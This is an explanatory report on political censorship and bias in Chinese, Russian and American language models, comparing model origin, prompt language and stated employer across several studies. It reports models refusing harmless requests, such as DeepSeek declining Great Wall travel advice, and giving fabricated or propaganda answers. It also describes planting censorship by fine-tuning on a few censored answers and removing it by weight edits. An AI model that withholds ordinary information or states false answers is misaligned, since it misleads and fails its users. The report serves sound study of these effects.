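# Political and language-dependent bias in Chinese, Russian and American language models

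## Model origin, prompt language and stated employer: what is compared and how

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, draft documents, write software and sort job applications. Chinese and American models often describe the same government or political dispute differently. A single model can also change its answer when the user switches from English to Chinese, or when someone tells it who it works for.

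Model origin is the country of the organisation that developed the model. Prompt language is the language of the prompt, the text that the user sends. The stated employer is the organisation for which, according to the prompt, the model works, writes code or screens applicants. A model developed in Hangzhou can answer a question in English for a firm in Ohio, and each of these three factors might bias the answer.

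### The model families

| Family | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou | China |
| Qwen | Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company | China |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI, Beijing | China |
| GLM | Zhipu AI, linked to Tsinghua University | China |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, Shanghai | China |
| GigaChat | Sberbank, a bank | Russia |
| YandexGPT | Yandex, a search company | Russia |
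| GPT | OpenAI | United States |
| Claude | Anthropic | United States |
| Gemini | Google | United States |
| Llama | Meta | United States |
| Grok | xAI | United States |

According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. The developers of all five Chinese families have published open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the models outside the developer's own service. Programmers around the world now build on Qwen in particular, so its political tendencies reach people who have never opened a Chinese app.

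### From training text to answer

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts the next fragment. The result is a base model, which can continue text but may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This shapes what it says and what it refuses. A political lean can enter through the mix of texts used in pre-training or through the examples and ratings used in post-training.

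When a company offers the model to users, a system prompt also gives it standing instructions before the user's message. Separate filtering programs may check the user's message and the model's answer, and block either. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the company's filters, but the model still has everything it learned in training.

CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, warns in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that the same prompt can produce different output through a chat app, the developer's programming interface (API) or a third-party host, since each may add its own system prompt or run a different variant. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, sent their questions through APIs. When they tried the products by hand, Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject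 and then erased the whole conversation, which an API test would not detect.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to capture the difference for Gemini by comparing answers collected with the adjustable safety filters off to answers from a rerun at the default setting, which app users cannot change. But the two runs also used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filters.

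### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose researchers ask two models the same hundred questions about Chinese policy and count the answers favourable to the Chinese government.

| Model origin | Prompt language | Stated employer | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | none | 20% |
| American | Chinese | none | 40% |
| American | English | a Chinese ministry | 45% |
| Chinese | English | none | 30% |
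| Chinese | Chinese | none | 55% |
| Chinese | Chinese | a Chinese ministry | 70% |

When the American and Chinese models are both prompted in English with no stated employer, they differ by 10 points. Switching the prompt to Chinese moves the American model by 20 points, and naming the ministry as the employer moves it by 25. Comparing the American model in English with no employer to the Chinese model in Chinese working for the ministry therefore gives a gap of 50 points that reflects language and employer as well as origin.

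The effect of origin also varies with prompt language here, from 10 points in English to 15 in Chinese. Real data can show the same pattern. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and found next to no propaganda in English, with 1 answer in 1,200 from R1 and 2 from o3-mini-high. In Chinese, R1 gave about one and a half times as many propaganda-laden answers as the American model, a difference that an English-only test would have missed.

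Chinese is written in two scripts, Simplified on the mainland and Traditional in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified characters but not in Traditional ones. Where a study separates the scripts, this report counts them as separate prompt languages.

Translating prompts can introduce other differences between them. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) translated whole scenarios rather than just the closing question, which avoids prompts that mix English and Chinese. But they had the Chinese versions written in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so the Chinese prompts differ from the English ones in register as well as language.

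Origin is the hardest of the three to vary on its own, because models from different countries also differ in size, age, training data and post-training. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) therefore treat origin as a proxy for all of that context. The stated employer is easier to change, but it also needs a control run with no employer and another with an employer of a different nationality, in case any official-sounding name makes the answers more cautious.

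### What the measures count

The crudest measure is the refusal rate. Hard censorship means a refusal, an error message or a canned reply in place of an answer. Noels and colleagues attribute errors and replies repeated word for word to filters outside the model, and refusals whose wording varies to post-training. Pan and Xu detect refusals with a list of phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", combined with a 100-character limit, and report over 90 percent agreement with human and model evaluations. Their list also includes "I do not know", so their method counts a short, honest admission of ignorance as a refusal but does not count a long evasion.

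Measuring factual errors catches some of what counting refusals misses. Pan and Xu mark an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacks the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu must state that she is a journalist who was arrested. But an error about her could result from deliberate training or from a lack of training data. The threshold also misses soft censorship, where an answer is partly correct but omits or plays down key facts. To find omissions, Noels and colleagues treated a fact about a politician as expected if a set share of the models mentioned it. This method cannot detect the omission of a fact that no model mentions.

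Stance is whether a text is for, neutral towards or against the issue it discusses. Lim and Röttger use a scale from 1 ("only pro") to 5 ("only con"), with a separate label for refusals, taken from *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of realistic writing requests. A judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers, assigns the labels and sometimes makes mistakes. On F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Lim and Röttger's judge scored 0.813 against human labels, whereas two versions of GPT-4o scored between 0.62 and 0.75 in *IssueBench*'s tests. Stance labels do not measure whether a text is true, and "pro" does not always mean favourable to the country concerned. For example, one of Lim and Röttger's US-related issues is China's publication of a report on American human rights, and a "pro" text on that issue is unlikely to be pro-American.

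A judge can compare two answers and pick the one more favourable to a government, rather than labelling each answer alone. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human raters and judge models compare answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. If language made no difference, the Chinese-prompted answer should win half the time, and they checked this baseline with questions unrelated to China. A win doesn't show how much more favourable an answer is, since both may be harshly critical and one only slightly less so.

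Judges can also favour whichever text comes first. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the roles of two countries in a hypothetical conflict, therefore averages the scores over both orders and repeats the scoring with the country names hidden from the judge. Even so, it found a preference within some pairs of invented countries. Aurelia tended to be favoured over Ferrum, perhaps because of how the names sound. A small preference between two real countries may therefore not reflect loyalty.

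Forced choice dispenses with the judge. Bladon and Bent describe an incident between two countries, ask which acted more justifiably, A or B, and read off the probability that the model gives each letter as its next fragment of text. The score is in log-odds, using the natural logarithm:

log-odds = log P(A) − log P(B) = log [P(A) / P(B)]

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A score of +1 means odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, and a score of +3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. If A and B are the only options, these odds correspond to splits of 73 to 27 percent and 95 to 5 percent.

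Some models favor the option labeled A, so Bladon and Bent run each case with the countries in both positions. If China scores +1.5 as option A and +0.5 as option B, the average, +1, is the preference for China, and the remaining 0.5 is the preference for the letter. They also ask which country acted *less* justifiably and keep only scenarios where the preferred answer generally reverses.

They cannot correct for a model that is likely to answer with something other than A or B. Mistral's chat model, from France, put only 9 percent of its probability on A and B combined when prompted in English, so its score reflects only a small part of its behaviour. A score near zero may mean that the model has no preference, or that the question failed to reveal one.

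To test for bias in hiring, researchers give a model two copies of the same application that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare how often each succeeds. If 62 percent of the applications with one group's names get an interview and 58 percent of those with the other group's names do, the gap is four percentage points. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring with American names, acknowledges that names can signal age, class and region as well as race and sex. The gap also doesn't measure how well the model judges applicants, since a model that picked them at random would have a gap of zero on average.

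### Biased compared with what?

Each of these numbers depends on a reference point, and the reference points differ. Pan and Xu list three notions of bias: an unbalanced picture of reality, a distortion of facts, and the enforcement of an ideological view. An essay on the treatment of Uyghurs that gives equal room to critics and to Beijing would score at the midpoint of a stance scale, but it could still badly distort the documentary record. If a model answers differently in Chinese and English, that difference alone does not show which answer is biased, or whether both are. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compares nine models from four countries, rightly devotes an appendix to validating its neutral point.

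"Pro-China lean" means agreement with official Chinese positions, or favourable treatment of the Chinese government, as a given study scores it. Showing that such a position is also false requires separate evidence.

### China's Interim Measures

"Chinese origin" includes the law that developers work under, which differs from the rules for Russian developers. On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity, or amounts to "endangering national security and interests or harming the nation's image". It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by race, nationality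 and sex, among other grounds. If illegal content appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct it by measures such as further training, and report it.

Under Article 17, services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that in practice there are two filings, an algorithm filing with the central regulator and a generative AI filing through its provincial office. An app that only calls a model already on file registers locally instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025)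 reported 346 filed services in March 2025, including DeepSeek's.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the tests in detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued this national standard, which supports the filing process, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 types of risk, with violations of socialist values at the top, and calls for at least 10,000 filter keywords and 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of the listed risks. Developers must also reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", so the standard applies to pre-training as well as post-training.

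A model also cannot pass by refusing to answer questions about China. One bank of test questions covers topics it should refuse, and another, of at least 500 questions, covers topics it should answer, including China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. According to CEIAS, a model may wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of the questions in the second bank. This gives developers a reason to train models to give approved answers, which a refusal rate would not detect. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that its more demanding parts are strictly enforced, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison of models does not establish that regulation caused the censorship they observed.

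They also describe the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release, but the text is narrower. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 22 counts offering a model through an API as a service. The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. On the wording of Article 2, they also do not cover a firm in Berlin that runs a downloaded Qwen model for German customers. Alibaba's keyword filters do not affect the firm either, because they run on Alibaba's servers. But if Alibaba retrained the model to remove an unwelcome answer and published the retrained weights, the firm's downloaded copy includes that change.

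## Refusals and false answers on 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, asked four Chinese and five American models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. Their paper came out in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, although seven of the nine models date from 2023.

### The questions

The questions come from three sources. Some concern events censored on Chinese social media, which Pan had catalogued in earlier research. Others concern events that Human Rights Watch covered in its China reports from 2015 to 2022. The rest come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. The set includes topics the government tries to suppress entirely, such as protests and dissidents, and topics on which it censors views that depart from its own, such as Taiwan and ethnic minorities. It also includes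 George Orwell's *1984*.

The researchers asked each model all 145 questions in each of 100 conversations per language, in a new random order each time. That gives 14,500 answers per model in each language, so the rate for any one model is quite precise, but the study covers only four Chinese models. The researchers asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not always complete 100 conversations with it. The Llama 2 models sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, and the researchers translated those answers.

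### Refusals and errors

| Model | Origin | Year | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 and GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | between 0 and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
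| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. The Chinese models also differed widely from one another, with ChatGLM closer to the American models than to BaiChuan.

Pan and Xu also measured the length of the answers because they expected censored answers to be shorter. BaiChuan averaged only 172 characters, and GPT-4o wrote the most. Refusals are short and could explain this result by themselves, but the Chinese models still wrote less on average after the researchers removed them. Length is the weakest of their three measures, since a short answer can be complete.

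The Chinese and American models overlap in accuracy. The GPT models gave completely inaccurate answers between 6 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 8.32 percent for BaiChuan, with ChatGLM close behind, and around 22 percent for DeepSeek. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of this comparison because translation could introduce errors. BaiChuan's figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is, because it refused 60 percent of the questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. If the 8.32 percent is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. The accuracy labels agreed with human judgments 83 percent of the time, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

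Pan and Xu sort the false answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey national laws. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main facts. Asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In an example of fabrication, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

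The reply about Wei reads like something a developer wanted the model to say. The reply about Liu could be an ordinary hallucination, a false statement a model produces when it lacks the facts. The GPT models' error rate shows how often that happens without a Chinese regulator. DeepSeek made more than twice as many errors as the best GPT model, though it was one of the two newest models tested, so a general lack of ability is not a very convincing explanation for its score.

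A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist. Models can also refuse questions that have nothing to do with politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

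### Is regulation the cause?

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies withhold answers in order to comply with the Interim Measures and the censorship system behind them. The main alternatives they consider are that Chinese models learn from different text, or that their developers have different customers and fewer resources.

The researchers asked the questions in both Chinese and English to test whether training text could explain the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed much of the discussion of protests from the Chinese internet, so if these gaps alone caused the refusals, the models should refuse mainly in Chinese. They did tend to refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

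This is good evidence that a model's country of origin affects refusals more than the prompt language does. It is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because a Chinese developer can filter its English text too, and what a model learns in one language can carry over to another.

In their other test, they separately analyzed the 30 least sensitive questions, which exclude dissidents and crackdowns. They chose these by their own judgment, then searched for each topic on Baidu, a Chinese search engine that censors its results, to check that information was available. On these questions the Chinese models refused far less often, and their answers were about as long as the American models'. If a company has too little computing power, its model should do badly on harmless questions too, so this result is evidence against limited resources as the explanation. Differences in what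 customers want are harder to rule out, since Chinese users might want a chatbot to be cautious only on sensitive topics.

The Baidu check also can't separate the effects of a topic's sensitivity and the amount of Chinese text a model can learn from. More of that text probably survives on topics that Baidu's censors leave alone.

GPT-3.5 never refused, though the GPT models as a group got some answers wrong. If a model mostly makes things up when text is missing from its training data, a refusal rate of 60 percent looks more like a developer's decision than a gap in that data.

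Pan and Xu also point out that their version of ChatGLM, which came out before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, refused least of the four Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may have made its developers less cautious. ChatGLM also refused more than three times as often as any American model, so the Measures can't explain the whole gap. China already held internet companies responsible for censoring their own platforms before the Measures.

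This evidence cannot prove that regulation is the cause. Only the Chinese companies in the study are subject to Chinese regulation, but the two groups may also differ in other ways that could explain the results, such as their staff, data or customers. A stronger design would compare versions of one company's model that differ only in whether the rules apply to them.

The regulator's own account is more direct evidence that it intervenes. Pan and Xu report that after a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that BaiChuan's developer had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The campaign came two years after the BaiChuan model in the study, so it doesn't explain that model's 60 percent. But it suggests that regulation and training text may not be rival explanations,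 since the regulator also influences the choice of training text.

### Newer models

In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put the 145 questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The results appear in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by a volunteer news site. A judge model labelled 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored, or 86.7 percent. Interpretic then modified the weights and ran the questions again, and the judge labelled only 4 answers as censored. (Pan and Xu's own division would leave 115 sensitive questions, so Interpretic seems to have drawn the line slightly differently.)

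The 86.7 percent and DeepSeek's 36 percent measure different things, so they don't show that censorship has more than doubled. Pan and Xu counted short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot", across all 145 questions. A judge that looks for censorship can also count a long, fluent answer that repeats the official position, and Interpretic's percentage leaves out the less sensitive questions. This comparison includes no refusal rate for Qwen3.8-27B measured by Pan and Xu's method.

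Interpretic does not name the judge model or report whether anyone checked its labels by hand. It describes the modification only as a "targeted weight edit". Because Interpretic publishes the modified model, it has an interest in a high score before the edit and a low one after. No one had independently replicated the result by 1 November. Still, random labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 98 to 4. The lower score does not mean the new answers are true, and Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may be wrong.

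The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger test on 28 September 2026, with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects including Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and internet censorship. According to the Czech news report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (Jarvis AI, 2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to 17 to 41 percent of the questions. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

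Aleph Alpha also tested models from outside China. Mistral Small, from France, gave a balanced answer 92 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the United States, did so 70 percent of the time. Claude's result suggests that "not balanced" covers a good deal besides Chinese censorship. The gap between Claude and the best Chinese model is 29 points, not much more than the 22 points between Claude and Mistral. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the Chinese results, though it did publish its method and sample answers.

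Counting refusals is no longer enough, as one of those answers shows. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. Pan and Xu's test would not count such an answer as a refusal, so Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, scores agreement with official positions instead.

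### The company's service or the downloaded weights

None of these tests shows whether the censorship comes from the company's filters or from the model's weights. Filters certainly play a part. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes a keyword filter that forces the user to restart the conversation if it finds a banned term, which matches Pan and Xu's experience with Ernie Bot. Setting an account's location outside China does not necessarily avoid the censorship. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, investigators set their accounts on three Chinese chatbots to New York, wrote in Simplified Chinese, and still received the government's authorised wording on the legitimacy of one-party rule.

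Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for both kinds of censorship in DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model that writes out its working before its final answer, and DeepSeek's API returns both. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one.

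Only 12 topics produced no answer. For four of them the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned an empty reply. In another 72 cases, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. The error messages must come from the service, but the answers without the keywords could come from either the service or the model.

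Qiu and colleagues then tried to measure subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "government" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. It is unclear how much this proves, because the missing words also include "review", "dimension" and "suggestion", which a model might use when commenting on text it has been given. V3 is also censored, so it makes a poor standard for an uncensored answer.

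### What the downloaded R1 does

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1's open weights without DeepSeek's filters. They first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects was useless for this because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China.

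The researchers collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They ran the rest through R1 and kept the ones it censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts. R1 openly refused 2.7 percent of these. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer that praised China or restated the country's position. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

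The researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so those prompts can't show how often it censors. To measure the rate, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90 percent on 86 of them. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at about 67 percent.

Naseh and colleagues also translated the 10,030 prompts. R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The English figure is 100 percent because the set includes only prompts that R1 censored in English, so these results don't show that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. The drop in Korean and Farsi is still large, and they suggest that DeepSeek may have put less effort into training R1 to censor in those languages.

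The stock answers also undermine the previous section's rule of thumb that replies repeated word for word come from filters outside the model, because R1 can produce a standard official paragraph or apology from its weights alone.

### Why the results for R1 differ

Qiu and colleagues found blocked or off-topic answers for 84 of 646 topics, or 13 percent, while Naseh and colleagues found nearly total censorship on most topics in *R1dacted*. The high rates in *R1dacted* come from the full R1. The smaller "distilled" models in the same paper showed almost no censorship, so Qiu and colleagues are wrong to suggest that the results differ because the other team tested distilled models with stricter moderation.

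A better explanation is that the two teams counted different things. The stock paragraph about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it would pass a keyword test. The form of the request may also matter, because Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on a topic, whereas Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. The difference in requests might also explain why Qiu and colleagues got on-topic reasoning for every topic that produced a reply, while the censored answers in *R1dacted* had no reasoning.

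The results of Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, are harder to fit in. They put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 twice, once through DeepSeek's own API and once through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon hosts other companies' models. They also asked six other models. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each model was from the rest:

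deviation of a model = average of [1 − cos(its answer, another model's answer)]

The score is averaged over all the questions and all the other models. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a model that answers like the other models scores close to zero. R1 on DeepSeek's service scored 0.056, against 0.023 for the comparison models. R1 on Amazon scored 0.029, no higher than the others.

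Two judge models rated each answer for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing on a 10-point scale, and their ratings showed the same pattern. On the median question, R1 on DeepSeek's service scored 6 or 7 points worse than its peers, depending on the judge, while R1 on Amazon scored about the same as its peers. Neither version's scores deviated unusually on 100 sensitive questions about the United States.

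The method measures difference from the comparison models, most of which were Western, rather than censorship itself. But this can't explain the gap between the two copies of R1, because both were asked the same questions and compared with the same models.

On its own, this result would suggest that DeepSeek's censorship comes from its service and not from the model's weights. *R1dacted* found that the downloaded weights also censored answers, with no DeepSeek service involved, so that can't be true in general. Both findings can be true if Amazon's setup changed how the model behaved, for instance through different standing instructions or a different format around the user's question. R1 skipped its reasoning when it gave censored answers, so anything that affects whether it reasons could matter a lot. Arbabi and Kerschbaum establish that the copies shared a name and an architecture but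 not that their weights were identical, so they may also have been different versions of R1. Running the 2,880 questions from *R1dacted* on Amazon's copy would do much to settle this.

| Model | Where it ran | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Downloaded weights | Stock answers and refusals on 2,880 questions | Over 90% on 86 of 96 topics |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's API | Blocked and off-topic answers on 646 topics | 13% |
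| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's API | Difference from other models on 100 questions | Large |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | Difference from other models on the same 100 questions | None beyond the usual |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft Azure | Stock answers and refusals on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Downloaded weights | Clear refusals on the same 10,030 prompts | 13 prompts |

The last two rows also come from Naseh and colleagues. V3 still censored some answers when run on Microsoft's cloud, so moving a Chinese model to an American host does not reliably remove the behaviour. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, hardly ever refused when the researchers ran it themselves but was much stricter in Alibaba's web chat, so most of the censorship there seems to come from the service. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, Interpretic's result suggests that the censorship is in the model's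 weights, since editing them could not have removed a filter on Alibaba's servers.

### Passing censorship on to other models

Censorship in the weights could also spread through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored their answers to only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 prompts.

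The likely reason is that DeepSeek's distillation data contained very few censored answers, since the behaviour is easy to pass on. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. The censorship also spread to other Chinese topics, while scores in mathematics and science barely changed.

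Reports on newer models conflict. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It blames roughly 3,500 training examples from DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in total, though Jarvis AI rightly treats this as an interpretation. The American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or "whitewashed" them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presents the outcome as evidence against the fear that Chinese political ideas spread this way. Nvidia's 3,500 examples are less than 0.04 percent of its training set, far below the 1 percent that Naseh and colleagues used. Finding out whether these examples were responsible would therefore require a version of Nemotron trained without them.

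## The same political issues written about in English and in Chinese

A model can answer every question and still favor one side. Lim and Röttger measured this by having two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) write about the same 60 political issues in English and in Chinese. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, but all four models date from 2024 or 2025.

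### From news articles to prompts

The issues come from 13,374 news articles. Seven American outlets, including CNN and Fox News, supplied 6,382 articles that mention China, and Chinese outlets such as Xinhua supplied 6,992 that mention the United States. The researchers used software to group similar articles, then chose 30 issues from each country's coverage of the other.

The China-related issues are therefore those American journalists write about, such as cyber-espionage, fentanyl and the treatment of Uyghurs. The US-related issues, such as gun violence and Boeing's safety failures, are those that interest Chinese media. Both lists are probably harsher than a neutral selection would be, though this affects English and Chinese prompts alike. A few issues on the US list are really about China, including panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia.

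Lim and Röttger combined each issue with 100 templates from *IssueBench*, which they translated into Chinese by hand. One template asks for a letter to the user's boss about the issue, and another asks for the plot of a novel. They also phrased each issue in three ways:

60 issues × 100 templates × 3 phrasings × 2 languages = 36,000 prompts

Each model answered every prompt once, but the counts in the paper's appendix imply that the stance results use only 12,000 answers per model, the number a single phrasing would give. That is still 100 answers per model on each issue in each language.

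A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the texts on the five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers chose it from six candidates because its labels best matched human labels on 500 answers, half in each language. Two annotators labelled the answers in each language, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.772 in English and 0.761 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

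For this study, the judge most needs to be equally accurate in both languages, because one that scored Chinese texts too generously would create a language effect by itself. Gemini's F1 score was 0.809 in English and 0.802 in Chinese. These similar scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because the judge could still make mistakes in opposite directions in the two languages.

### Favourable and critical texts

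The table gives the share of texts on China-related issues that the judge labelled "only pro", and the share it labelled "mostly con" or "only con".

| Model | Only pro, English | Only pro, Chinese | Con, English | Con, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
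| American average | 6.5% | 19.4% | 36.6% | 25.3% |
| Chinese average | 8.6% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 12.8% |

The Chinese models wrote wholly favourable texts more often than the American ones, by about 2 percentage points in English and about 10 in Chinese.

The American models' texts also differed a great deal between the two languages. GPT-4o-mini wrote wholly favourable texts more often in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, it wrote mostly neutral texts in English but usually supportive ones in Chinese. Across all the China-related issues, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Qwen each wrote more critical than favourable texts in English and more favourable than critical ones in Chinese. Llama was the only model that wrote more critical than favourable texts in both languages.

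Part of this shift may be unrelated to China, because all four models also wrote more wholly favourable texts on US-related issues when prompted in Chinese. The average rose by about 7 points on US-related issues and 13 on China-related ones for the American models, and by 5 and 21 for the Chinese models. If the rise on US-related issues reflects a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese, that tendency could account for about half of the American models' shift on China but only a quarter of the Chinese models'. This calculation is rough because a favourable text about panda diplomacy also favours China.

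Lim and Röttger conclude that models favour China and disfavour the United States when prompted in Chinese. Their totals support the claim about China for all four models, but the claim about the United States only for the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. For both of these, the share of critical texts on US-related issues rose from 19 percent with English prompts to 30 percent with Chinese prompts. It fell slightly for GPT-4o-mini, from 10.5 to 8.1 percent, and for Llama, from 17.8 to 16.3 percent.

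### Comparing the language effect with the origin effect

To compare the two effects issue by issue, the researchers needed one number for how far apart two sets of labels are. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the shares of each label in one set of texts, Q the shares in the other, and M the average of the two:

M = ½ (P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

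The result is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and reaches its maximum if they have no label in common. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

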